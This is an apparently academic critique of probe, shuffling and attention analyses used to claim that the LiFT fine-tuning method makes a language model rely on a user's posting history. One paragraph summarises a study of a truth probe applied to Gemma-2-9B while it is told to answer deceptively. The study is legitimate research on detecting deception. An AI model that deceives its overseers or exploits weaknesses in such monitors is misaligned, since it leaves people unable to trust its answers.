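The closest published parallel to LiFT is a study of online shopping, *Lost in Sequence* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It tested four recommender systems built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, three of them fine-tuned with LoRA. Each system read a customer's past Amazon purchases and picked the next one from a list of candidates. The prompt stated that the purchases were in order and gave each a number and a date. For comparison, the study included SASRec, a much smaller network designed for sequences.

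In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained each system twice, once on true sequences and once on shuffled ones, and tested both versions on true sequences. The score is higher when a system ranks the actual next purchase closer to the top of 100 candidates. The table gives the change in score after shuffled training for three product categories. LLM-SRec is a fifth Llama system, which Kim and colleagues designed.

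| System | Scientific | Electronics | CDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | −7.9% | −7.2% | −4.0% |
| TALLRec | −0.2% | −1.2% | −3.1% |
| LLaRA | +2.7% | +1.5% | +9.4% |
| CoLLM | +2.3% | +2.8% | −0.3% |
| A-LLMRec | +3.4% | −1.8% | −1.3% |
| LLM-SRec | −4.8% | −6.8% | −5.1% |

SASRec lost accuracy in every category, so the order of purchases did carry information. The four existing Llama systems mostly did as well without it. Their scores also barely changed when Kim and colleagues shuffled the sequences at test time, while SASRec's fell considerably. Shuffling also changed the vectors representing each customer less in the Llama systems than in SASRec. The cosine similarity between the vectors from the true and the shuffled sequence (1 means the same direction) was between .86 and .98 for the four Llama systems, and between .65 and .75 for SASRec.

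So a language model can train on dated sequences, for a task about sequences, with prompts that state the order, and still not come to rely on that order. LLM-SRec shows that training can produce this reliance. It learns to match SASRec's summary of each customer, and training on shuffled sequences lowers its performance about as much as it lowers SASRec's. When Kim and colleagues removed the matching objective and a second objective that keeps the customers' vectors distinct, shuffled training lowered the system's performance by only 1% to 3%.

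These shuffles moved only the product names and their vectors, leaving the numbers and dates in place. *MambaTG* (2026), a study of networks that predict links between people or things, instead moves each timestamp with its event. Results from the two designs are not directly comparable, for the reason given above about LiFT's indices.

### Shuffled health records and timelines

Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used data much like LiFT's in *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder, to distinguish 500 Reddit users who later posted in a forum about suicidal thoughts from 500 who never took part in mental-health forums. Shuffling the posts lowered F1 from .84 to .74 when the model read the users' own posts, and from .90 to .73 when it also read posts by people they often interacted with.

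These are large drops, but they may not be due to order alone. The software cuts off any text beyond the model's limit of 512 tokens, so shuffling a long timeline changes which posts the model sees as well as their order. Shimgekar and colleagues do not say whether they shuffled the training data, the test data or both. An experiment that chose the posts before shuffling them would show how much of the drops comes from order.

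A language model was less sensitive than a specialized network to the same kind of shuffle in fetal heart monitoring. In *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025), AUROC fell from .849 to .813 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that read the recordings as text. It fell from .824 to .675 for a convolutional network, about four times as much.

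*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) gives reason for caution about treating a shuffle effect as a sign of reasoning over time. The study tests how language models judge the urgency of medical cases as information arrives. Shuffling the input changed every model's accuracy at every stage, but removing any of three intervals of the input changed almost nothing. Removing the patient's main complaint had a lasting effect. The models were sensitive to the order of the input but made little use of much of its content, and shuffling may have mattered mainly because it moved the main complaint.

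A shuffle may have no effect because the task itself depends little on order. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) compares a network that reads a user's posts in sequence with simpler methods that ignore order. In predicting who would eventually seek help, the sequence network scored .790 and a method that averages the same kind of post representations scored .758 (where .5 is guessing). In predicting how soon they would seek help, the sequence network scored .667 and a word-count method scored .698. A shuffle test on that second task might find no order reliance even in an excellent model, because order added little useful information.

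A good test therefore includes evidence that the order is informative, as SASRec provided for the shopping data. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which deals with long records of personal behaviour, adds a control encoder that cannot represent order. Shuffling five-day blocks of those records destroyed 9% to 17% of the information about a person's changing state. There is no comparable figure for TalkLife. The older models described earlier gained .046 in macro-F1 from reading the rest of the timeline, including later posts, but that gain combines the effects of content and order. If the part due to order is only .01 or .02, detecting it will take many test posts.

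### The order of training is a different matter

A language model's activations also carry traces of another kind of order, the sequence in which it learned things. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model in sequence on six sets of questions about famous people, with made-up names in place of the real ones. A linear probe could tell names in the first set from names in the sixth with over 90% accuracy, including names the probe had not trained on. After some further fine-tuning, the model could identify which set a new name came from about 80% of the time. When they instead trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, the probe still reached about 63%, against 50% for guessing.

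Each of those test prompts was a single question about one name, with no history, so the probe was detecting when the name had appeared in training, not the position of anything in the prompt. LiFT also trains in sequence, on counselling sessions, then rumour threads, then mood timelines. A probe that separated counselling text from mood timelines in a LiFT model might be detecting the stage of training or just the topic, and would not show how the model tracks a user from one day to the next.

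Ali and colleagues mostly avoid this confusion by running their internal analyses on TalkLife alone, where all the text belongs to one stage. But the two models they compare still differ in how recently they were trained on such text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the six sets also fell in training order along the direction that separates familiar from unfamiliar names, so recent exposure by itself can shift a model's activations. Shuffling the posts in a prompt separates the two kinds of order, because it changes the sequence of events without changing the model's training.

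## What a linear probe on the history shows

A linear probe examines the model's hidden states and, unlike the shuffling tests, leaves the prompt unchanged. It is the first of the four analyses behind the LiFT claim.

### The procedure and the result

To probe the history at one layer, a researcher averages the hidden states of its tokens, which gives one vector of 4,096 numbers per example in OLMo-7B, however long the history is. The researcher rescales each number to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the examples, and then fits a logistic regression:

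$$P(y = c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot z + b_c)}{\sum_{k} \exp(w_k \cdot z + b_k)}$$

Here $z$ is the rescaled average, $y$ is the label of the current post, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and offset for class $c$. With three classes, the probe has about 12,300 parameters to fit.

Ali and colleagues also balance the classes, so that the probe cannot do well in training by always predicting "no change". The usual method weights each example by $N/(3n_c)$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $n_c$ is the number in its class. With the class counts of the full TalkLife dataset, one switch would weigh as much as 18 posts without a change.

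A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, on up to about 4,000 examples. The whole TalkLife test set has only about 3,700 posts, so a good fit is weak evidence by itself, and the probe has to be scored on examples it was not fitted on. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the examples into five parts, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Ali and colleagues use stratified folds, so each part has about the same mix of labels.

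Ali and colleagues repeat the procedure at different layers of OLMo-7B, before and after LiFT, using four vectors: the averages over the history, the demonstrations, and the current post, and the vector for the current post's last token. After LiFT, the label was easier to decode from the history average, mainly in the early-to-middle layers, but harder to decode from the current post's average and last token. They take this to mean that LiFT "shifts task-relevant information toward history representations" rather than simply improving the classification of the current post.

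### A model can depend on history that does not reveal the label

Suppose a user's mood is either good or bad, set by a separate fair coin flip for each post. Let $p$ be the mood of the earlier post and $c$ the mood of the current one. The label is "change" when the two differ.

| Earlier mood $p$ | Current mood $c$ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | no change |
| good | bad | change |
| bad | good | change |
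| bad | bad | no change |

A perfect detector gets all four cases right. It depends completely on the history, because changing $p$ always reverses its answer. Without the history, its accuracy would fall from 100% to chance, which is 50%.

Now train a probe to predict the label from the detector's history tokens. These tokens come before the current post, so their hidden states can reflect $p$ but not $c$. And $p$ alone gives no clue to the label:

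$$P(\text{change} \mid p = \text{good}) = P(\text{change} \mid p = \text{bad}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

No probe of any kind, at any layer, can do better than guessing. If we measured reliance by how well the label can be decoded from the history, we would conclude that this detector ignores the history.

The relevant probe predicts $p$. On the history tokens it would succeed with almost any model, since those tokens contain the user's own words. It would be more informative at the tokens of the current post or after them, because information about the earlier mood can reach those tokens only through attention. TalkLife suits this test because its users choose an emotion for each post, and a researcher could use those choices as the values of $p$.

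The label can be decoded only from hidden states that contain information about both $p$ and $c$, and even then a linear probe may fail to decode it. If a hidden state represents $p$ along one direction and $c$ along another, the four combinations lie at the corners of a square, with the two "change" cases at opposite corners. No straight line separates those two cases from the others. The probe can succeed only once the model has compared $p$ and $c$ and represents the result along a separate direction.

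If fine-tuning taught a model to compare the current post with the history, one would expect the label to become easier to decode in the current post or after it. LiFT made the label harder to decode at both places in the current post that Ali and colleagues probed. This result is unexpected if their conclusion is right, but it does not refute the conclusion, because the comparison might happen at a later token.

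Real moods depend partly on earlier moods, so a history can help predict the next label. If good and bad earlier moods are equally common, and a change follows a bad mood 60% of the time and a good mood 10% of the time, someone who sees only the earlier mood can predict the label with 75% accuracy, compared with 65% for always answering "no change". A probe on the history measures this kind of prediction. Prediction would be even easier if the prompts contained the earlier posts' labels, as LiFT's template suggests.

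### A model can ignore what a probe finds

Conversely, a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's answer. For example, a model might answer "change" whenever the current mood is bad, in which case altering the earlier mood $p$ never alters its answer. A probe for $p$ could still score 100% on the history tokens, because the model has to process the words that express the earlier mood.

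Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, put the distinction in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $V$ be the correct answer, $H$ the hidden state at the position where the model answers, and $Y$ the answer it gives. Then

$$I_{\text{used}} = I(V;Y) \;\le\; I(V;H) = I_{\text{available}}$$

The inequality holds because the model computes $Y$ from $H$, and no computation can add information about $V$. A probe gives a lower bound on the available information. If fine-tuning raises the probe's score, the model may have more information available, but it could use the same amount as before or less.

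Karim and colleagues found a large gap between what a probe could recover from Qwen2.5-3B and what the model answered. Their prompts assign a word to one key, then a different word to a second key, with filler text after each, and finally ask for the first word. With 256 tokens of filler, the model answered correctly in 20% of 800 trials. In 64% of its errors (about 410 trials), it gave a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates. On those trials, a linear probe on the final-layer hidden state recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens of filler, the model was never right, but the probe still recovered 39% of the answers.

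Many of these errors came from a bias towards recent text. When Karim and colleagues lengthened the filler to 1,024 tokens but repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, the number of right answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. A mood classifier could fail in a similar way if its hidden states contained Monday's mood but its label depended only on Friday's words. However, Karim and colleagues used artificial prompts and leave open whether the same mechanisms explain failures on ordinary long texts.

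### Probes and interventions on the same hidden states

A stronger test of the relation between decodability and use measures both on the same hidden states. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a 12-layer vision transformer, a model that treats small patches of an image as tokens. The model produces its answer from an additional classification token, which gathers information from the patches. They fine-tuned it to count between one and ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy.

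They trained probes to recover the count from single tokens. They also moved tokens between images to see whether the answer changed. In one experiment, they took the token for a square in an image with two shapes and used it to replace the token for the same square in an image with one shape. When they did this in the middle layers, the model answered "two", even though the picture still had only one shape.

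| Token | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of moving the token |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle layers | low | changes the answer |
| Shape, last layers | over 90% | none |
| Classification token, middle layers | about 90% | none |

Both mismatches therefore occur within one small model. The result for the middle layers should be interpreted cautiously, because the probe had to identify the exact count out of ten, while the moved token only had to shift the answer from one to two. The token may have held only a rough count. In images with three or four shapes, moving tokens shifted the answer towards the other image's count, but often not all the way.

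The result for the last layers follows partly from the model's design. After the last attention step, information in a shape's token cannot reach the classification token. A language model has the same limitation. It computes its label from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and no attention follows the last layer, so the final-layer hidden states of the history tokens cannot affect the label. LiFT's history loss applies to those states, so it can influence the label only through the changes it causes in earlier layers.

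Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They applied it to Gemma-2-9B while instructing the model to answer deceptively. To see what the probe relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

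They then removed features from the hidden states and counted how many of the model's answers flipped.

| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% to 27%, depending on the number removed |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in the top row partly for their estimated effect on the output, so a large effect there is expected. The middle row is more informative because removing features that mattered greatly to the probe changed few of the model's answers, though it shifted the probe's reading by 24% (compared with 5% for the features high in both rankings). When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the rest, the difference in flipped answers was smaller (12% against 8.5%). The probe direction they started from also does, as a whole, affect the model's behaviour. Their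 result shows that a working probe can depend largely on features the model hardly uses, but not that probes generally find nothing useful.

Unlike these experiments, the LiFT analysis compares two language models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) compared four. They looked for directions in hidden states that represent what a thing belongs to, such as "part of France" for Paris. To test decodability, they used the directions to identify the correct category. To test control, they subtracted one direction, added another, such as "part of Germany", and checked whether the model then preferred the new category. The table gives the success rates for two of the models.

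| Model | Organisms: decoded | Organisms: controlled | Persons: decoded | Persons: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .75 | .53 | .88 | .64 |
| Qwen3 14B | .80 | .12 | .85 | .25 |

For organisms, decodability was slightly higher in the Qwen model, but control was more than four times as successful in the Llama model. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another direction or strength might have worked. Still, ranking these two models by decodability would put them in the wrong order for how much the directions control their answers. The same could happen when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

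### Other reasons why LiFT's probe scores could rise

Even as a finding about decodability alone, the increase has several possible explanations.

The most direct explanation for the higher probe score is the training objective. LiFT's history loss already trains a classifier to predict the same label from the same kind of average, so the higher score may show little more than that the training succeeded. However, the score increased mainly in the early-to-middle layers, while LiFT applies this loss at the end, so the loss may not be the whole explanation. Ali and colleagues could check by probing the version of OLMo-7B that they trained without the history loss, but they report only its task scores. They also say that the patching used test posts, but don't say whether the probes did. If the probes used posts from LiFT's training set, the hidden states could reflect labels that the model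 had memorized.

The embeddings that LiFT adds to the input are another possible explanation, and they would be consistent with an increase in the early layers. Their average over the history indicates roughly how many posts came before, which could help to predict the label. TalkLife's timelines centre on a change in how often the user posted, so if changes of mood cluster around the same time, they will be more common at some positions in the timeline than at others. Fitting a logistic regression on the number of earlier posts alone would show how well that number predicts the label.

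Another problem is that an average doesn't depend on the order of the things averaged. Before the first layer of the starting model, a history and its shuffled version have the same average, provided the shuffle moves whole posts and their labels with them. A user who wrote ten cheerful posts and then ten gloomy ones would look the same there as one who did the reverse, even though the first is in decline and the second is recovering. Later layers preserve some traces of order, because each token's hidden state draws on the tokens before it, but the probe's score doesn't separate the effect of those traces from that of the posts' content. It would be better to train a probe to distinguish true histories from shuffled ones, or to tell whether the user's gloomiest post came before or after the happiest.

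Averaging also dilutes the recent posts. With 18 earlier posts of 22 tokens each, the latest contributes only about 6% of the average, and one long post can outweigh several short ones. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes for the preferences of Gemma-3-27B did visibly worse on the average over the task text than on single tokens at the end of the user's turn. Probing the history average may therefore be a poor way to study how a model handles the latest change of mood.

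### Overlapping histories

The way in which researchers divide the examples can inflate a probe's score. LiFT makes one example from every post in a timeline, and each example's history contains all the earlier posts that fit in the prompt. The history of post 22 is the history of post 21 plus one more post. If posts are about equally long, and $g$ is the average hidden state over the new one, then

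$$\bar{h}_{m+1} \approx \bar{h}_m + \frac{1}{m+1}\,(g - \bar{h}_m)$$

where $\bar{h}_m$ is the average for a history of $m$ posts. With 20 earlier posts, adding another moves the average only 1/21 of the way towards the new post. Neighbouring examples therefore have nearly identical vectors. They often have the same label too, because most posts show no change and a change can span several posts.

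If a researcher assigns examples to five folds at random, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of a post's two neighbours is in the training folds. The probe can then get many labels right by finding the most similar vector in its training data, without learning anything about moods that would apply to a new user. Stratified folds do not prevent this, because they control only the mix of labels. Ali and colleagues do not say whether they kept each timeline within a single fold.

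This overlap affects the starting model too, so it would not by itself create a difference between the two models. But it could create one if LiFT's hidden states made timelines, or parts of a timeline, easier to tell apart, which the added position signals might do.

Grouped folds solve this problem by keeping all of a user's posts together. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, where they probed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for the difference between short-term and long-term choices. Each question came with one choice of each kind, and they kept both in the same part of the data so that the probe could not exploit the shared question. Sakata and colleagues went further and separated whole branches of their hierarchies. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and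 Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

### The token that the answer comes from

Ali and colleagues probed the last token of the current post, but the model produces its label from a later token, the marker that opens the answer. LiFT's main classifier also uses this marker. Label information that became harder to find in the current post may have become easier to find at the marker. The lower scores in the current post would then show only that the information had moved, and the model could have become better at classifying the current post without the history.

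The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the next move of two language models as they reasoned about a route through a grid. Using a measure that needs no labels, they chose tokens whose hidden states pointed strongly towards words about direction. In GPT-OSS-20B, probe accuracy was .12 to .16 higher on these tokens than on random tokens at every layer, but accuracy hardly varied between layers 11 and 20. They warn that a poor choice of layer or token can make information seem absent when it is not.

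Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran into this problem when they took hidden states from the end of the prompt, a line break that was the same in every example. Their best probe reached about 93% there and 99.2% at the last token of the text that described the choice. The best token therefore depends on the property and has to be found by trying several. For LiFT, an informative set would include the last token of each earlier post, the last token of the current post, and the marker that opens the answer. A higher score at the marker would again be partly a result of the training objective, but it would come from a hidden state that the model uses to write its label.

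Their study also shows that the best layer for decoding a property may not be the best layer for changing it. Their probes were most accurate at layer 26 of 36, but adding the long-term or short-term direction to the hidden states worked best at layers 19 to 22. They had another language model rate the resulting texts from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At the highest strength, intervening at layer 19 moved the average rating by +2.3 in one direction and −5.7 in the other, compared with +1.0 and −0.1 at layer 26.

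### Does it matter if the probes are only one of several analyses?

Ali and colleagues could answer that they did not rely on the probes alone. They also measured attention and used activation patching, which, unlike probing, intervenes in the model. On this view, the probes only need to locate information about the label, and the patching can show whether the model uses it.

Pairing the probes with a patching experiment is reasonable, and it answers the general objection that a model may not use the information a probe can decode. But it does not support the second half of the paper's conclusion, that the gains come from the history "rather than stronger local classification". The patching experiment alters only the history, so it cannot show whether the model also became better at classifying the current post. The main evidence that it did not is the lower probe score in the current post,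 and the probes did not cover the marker at which an improvement would matter most.

The analyses also concern different properties, so each result could be correct without supporting the other. The probes test how well a linear classifier can forecast the label from an average that largely ignores order, while the patching disturbs the order of the posts. A model could forecast better from the general mood of the history without being affected by its order. It could also depend on the order even if the label were impossible to forecast, as in a version of the coin-flip example with several earlier posts.

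### Control tasks and untrained models

A probe can score well because it has learned the task from its own training examples, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In work on parts of speech, a researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels the whole text accordingly, so that "walk" has the same arbitrary tag wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing which word has which. Its selectivity is

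$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that this matters for real tags too, because a probe can learn that "walk" is usually a verb without any information about its role in the sentence. One reason to prefer linear probes is that Hewitt and Liang found them more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech.

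A control task for timelines has to preserve the overlap between neighbouring examples. Shuffling the labels post by post, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did for their unrelated questions, would break up the runs of identical labels. The probe would then drop to chance even if its score on the real labels came entirely from recognizing timelines. It would be better to swap whole sequences of labels between users with timelines of similar length, so that each sequence kept its runs but was unrelated to the posts beside it. A probe that still predicted these labels well would be using the overlap or the position in the timeline.

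A weakness of selectivity is that accuracy on the control task depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy fell substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights instead of a trained one. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property, which assumes that control accuracy depends only on the probe. In a comparison like LiFT's, fine-tuning could change the control score and the real score at once. Reporting both scores for each model, and not just the difference, would make that visible.

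Models with random weights also serve as a baseline. Their hidden states still differ from word to word, so a probe can learn which words tend to go with which labels. The probe's score on such a model measures how well it can predict the label without anything the model learned in training. Hewitt and Liang report that, for parts of speech, a probe on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, was about as accurate as a probe on random representations, although its selectivity was much higher. For LiFT, a useful baseline would be a randomly initialized OLMo that receives the same place-in-timeline signals at every token. If switching on those signals also raised the probe's score on this model, the signals alone could account for part of LiFT's increase.

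### Removing what the probe found

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the hidden states and checking whether the answers change. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, called amnesic probing, in 2021. According to Tiwari and colleagues, Elazar's team found that how well a probe recovers a property does not necessarily match how important the property is for the model's task.

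In the simplest case, the probe distinguishes two classes along a single direction $w$. The researcher removes each hidden state's component along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

and lets the model continue from $h'$. If a new probe can still recover the property, the researcher finds its direction, removes that as well, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. In the coin-flip example, removing all information about the earlier mood from the history's hidden states would reduce the perfect detector to guessing. The model that ignores the earlier mood would give the same answers as before, even though a probe had found that mood just as easily in both.

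According to later work that Tiwari and colleagues cite, the removal must be complete and selective for the result to be trustworthy. If it is incomplete, the model may use what is left, and if it also removes other information, it could damage the answers for unrelated reasons. Complete removal is difficult in a timeline because, if a researcher removes the earlier mood at layer 5, the next layers may recover it from the words of the post, which are still represented in the hidden states. Removing it at every layer prevents this but makes unintended damage more likely. Removing random directions of the same number and size shows how much damage to expect from the operation itself.

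This method can also be used to compare models before and after training. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether training on images changes how a model reasons about text. They removed the direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B, which was trained on both. Its accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on written navigation puzzles but did not fall on logical expressions. None of 101 random directions had as large an effect. Removing the same text-image direction from LLaMA-7B, the matching model trained only on text, lowered its navigation accuracy by 2 points.

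In the same study, a probe alone would have been misleading for models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Zhang and colleagues could decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but they found no direction or small set of directions there whose removal specifically harmed spatial reasoning.

For LiFT, the corresponding experiment would remove the moods of earlier posts from the history's hidden states in both the starting and fine-tuned models, then count how many labels change in each. If LiFT had increased the model's reliance on those moods, removing them should change more labels in the fine-tuned model than in the starting one, whether or not the history average had become better at predicting the label.

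## What attention to recent posts shows

After the probes, Ali and colleagues measured attention, the only route from the earlier posts to the position where the model writes its label.

### From attention weights to shares

At each layer, the share of attention that a region $R$ of the prompt receives from the prediction position $T$, usually averaged over the $H$ heads, is

$$A_R = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in R} a^{(h)}_{T,j}$$

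Ali and colleagues use five regions: the instruction, the demonstrations, the history, the current post and everything else. They also compute a recency profile, which consists of the values $A_k / A_{\text{history}}$, where $A_k$ is the share of attention on the post $k$ places before the current one. These values add up to 1 over the history.

The paper reports two changes in OLMo-7B's attention on TalkLife after LiFT. More of the attention to the history falls on recent posts, and attention at the prediction position shifts from the instruction towards the history and the current post. The paper interprets these changes as evidence that the model actively uses temporal context when making predictions. It shows both changes in plots but doesn't give their sizes in the text.

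Dividing by the history's total hides how large that total is. The table shows one invented starting point and two possible outcomes of training.

| | Share of the whole history | Part of it on the latest post | Share of the latest post | Share of all older posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | .30 | 20% | .06 | .24 |
| After training, outcome A | .10 | 40% | .04 | .06 |
| After training, outcome B | .36 | 40% | .144 | .216 |

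In both A and B, the recency profile gives the latest post twice as much weight as before training, but in A that post receives a third less attention. LiFT's second finding is evidence against A, at least in layers where the history's share rose. Outcome B is consistent with both findings, but the older posts still receive less attention than before training. They would keep their .24 only if the history's total share rose to .40. Publishing each post's share without the division would show whether attention to that post rose or fell.

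### More weight on recent posts is not order reliance

A model that compares Friday's post only with Wednesday's would have the steepest possible recency profile, yet shuffling the posts before Wednesday would not change its answers. If LiFT had moved OLMo-7B towards this behaviour, the model would have put more weight on recent posts while making less use of the sequence.

A flat attention profile would be no better as evidence that a model relies on order. A model that checks whether the happiest post came before or after the gloomiest might have a nearly flat average profile, because those two posts could be anywhere in the timeline. But a model that averages the mood of all earlier posts and ignores their order would also have a flat profile.

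In LiFT's favour, a model with a steep attention profile may still use older posts. Wednesday's tokens can attend to Monday's, so by the later layers their hidden states may contain information about Monday's post, and attention to Wednesday's post could pass that information along. The profile measures only this last step, not the earlier attention from Wednesday's tokens to Monday's.

The steeper profile could also come from LiFT's added embeddings, which mark each token's distance from the current post. A head could learn to favour small distances regardless of the posts' content. Attention to the end of a sequence is also not unusual. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence spread over a sequence, measured attention from the final position in selected heads, using sequences of 20, 40 or 60 letters. Averaged over four models, attention concentrated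 on the first and last letters at every length.

### Why attention might leave the instruction

The markers that divide a LiFT prompt are new to the model's vocabulary, so the starting model has had no training on any of them, including the one that comes just before its answer. Training on the format could teach a model where the posts begin and end without teaching it anything about moods over time. It could also make the instruction less necessary, because the model would already have learned the task.

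The attention shares add up to 1, so if the instruction's share falls, the rest must rise in total. Suppose it falls from .40 to .10 and the other regions grow in proportion. The history's share rises from .20 to .30 and the current post's from .10 to .15. Both gain, as in LiFT, but the history still gets twice as much attention as the current post. The ratio of the two would therefore be more informative than either share. The current post's gain is also consistent with the model having become better at classifying that post alone, which is the explanation Ali and colleagues reject.

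The paper's ordinary fine-tuning baseline is a suitable control, but the paper reports only its task scores. If the baseline's attention shifted in the same way, familiarity with the format and the task would be enough to explain the result.

### A token can get most of the attention and contribute nothing

A token's effect on the label depends on what its value vector contains as well as on its attention weight. Let $u$ be the direction in hidden-state space that favours "switch" over "no change". With $v_j$ as the value vector after the head's final matrix multiplication, token $j$ pushes the decision by $a_j\,(v_j \cdot u)$. Treat each post in the three-post example as one token:

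| Post | Attention weight | $v_j \cdot u$ | Push towards "switch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | .10 | 3.0 | .30 |
| Wednesday | .60 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | .30 | 0.5 | .15 |

Wednesday's post receives 60% of the attention, but its value vector is at right angles to $u$ and adds nothing to the decision. Monday's post receives 10% of the attention and supplies two thirds of the total push of .45.

Wednesday's weight still affects the output indirectly, because it leaves less weight for the other posts. If a researcher blocks attention to Wednesday, the remaining weights become .25 and .75, and the total push rises to 1.125. The head's output changes a great deal, even though the content of Wednesday's post had not contributed to the decision.

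Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, turned this distinction into a measure of how much each token contributes to the output $o$ of an attention layer:

$$c_j = a_j \times \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \times \cos(v_j, o)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector, and how closely that vector points in the direction of the output (the cosine). In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contribution across all tokens. Excluding the first token raised this to 45%, and multiplying the weights by the cosine raised it to 83%. In four models, Cunningham and Cirone found that deleting the value vectors of the tokens ranked highest by contribution did more damage than deleting those of the tokens ranked highest by attention.

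The 45% figure is more relevant for comparing posts within a history, since no post contains the prompt's first token. Attention to a post is a rough guide to its contribution. But $c_j$ measures a contribution to one layer's output, and later layers may not use that contribution.

### Attention sinks

The first token is so different because it is usually an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink as a token that receives very large attention but contributes little to the meaning or the task. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful, and a sink can absorb the excess.

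A weight of 60% on such a token is realistic. In *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which compresses a text into vectors placed before the prompt, one of these vectors received 20% to 60% of the attention in some middle layers. The paper treats this as a correlation and tests the vector's causal role separately by blocking attention to it. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vectors of sinks in five open-weight models were short and pointed slightly against those of other tokens.

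Sinks do affect a model's predictions. As Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions of ordinary text got steadily worse. They suggest that the sink cancels the small contributions of many barely relevant tokens.

An attention sink can badly distort a curve of attention against distance. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention declines over 5 to 100 tokens. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, attention at a distance of 95 tokens was 13% of its level at 5 tokens. At 100 tokens it jumped to 367% of that level because their sampling included the first token of the text. They excluded that distance from the analysis.

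In LiFT's prompts, the instruction comes first, so the attention sink may fall inside the instruction region. The reported shift of attention away from the instruction could then come partly from a weaker sink, rather than from a change in how the model uses the instruction's words. Recomputing the attention shares without the first token would test this. The recency profile avoids the problem because it covers only the history.

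### When attention predicts an effect

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction in text classifiers, and that the weights agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention could still explain a prediction, since an explanation can be sound without being the only possible one. Dangal and Shakya point out that most of these early experiments used encoders rather than today's decoder-only models.

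Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested whether attention predicts the effect of removing text. They removed random parts of a text and measured the change in the probability of the model's response. Attention averaged over all heads predicted these changes well for some models and poorly for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini. They then learned a coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each. On new examples, the weighted sum performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every example. Attention weights can therefore be informative, but researchers first have to remove text to find out which heads matter. Ali and colleagues report attention by layer without this calibration.

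How closely attention tracks performance also depends on the task. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) studied retrieval from long texts in more than 126,000 trials. When the texts contained conflicting items, attention to the relevant evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variance in how much retrieval suffered, while text length explained 2% to 8%. Without conflicting items, attention explained only 2% to 10%. A Qwen model could lose about half of its attention to the evidence with little harm to retrieval, but failed abruptly beyond that point. A moderate shift in attention like LiFT's might therefore not change the labels.

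Dangal and Shakya tested the effect of attention by increasing it on articles, prepositions and punctuation. An increase of 16% to 24% had no effect on the performance of GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. However, they confirmed the increase only at a distance of 5 tokens and also measured performance at longer distances, where the intervention may have been weaker.

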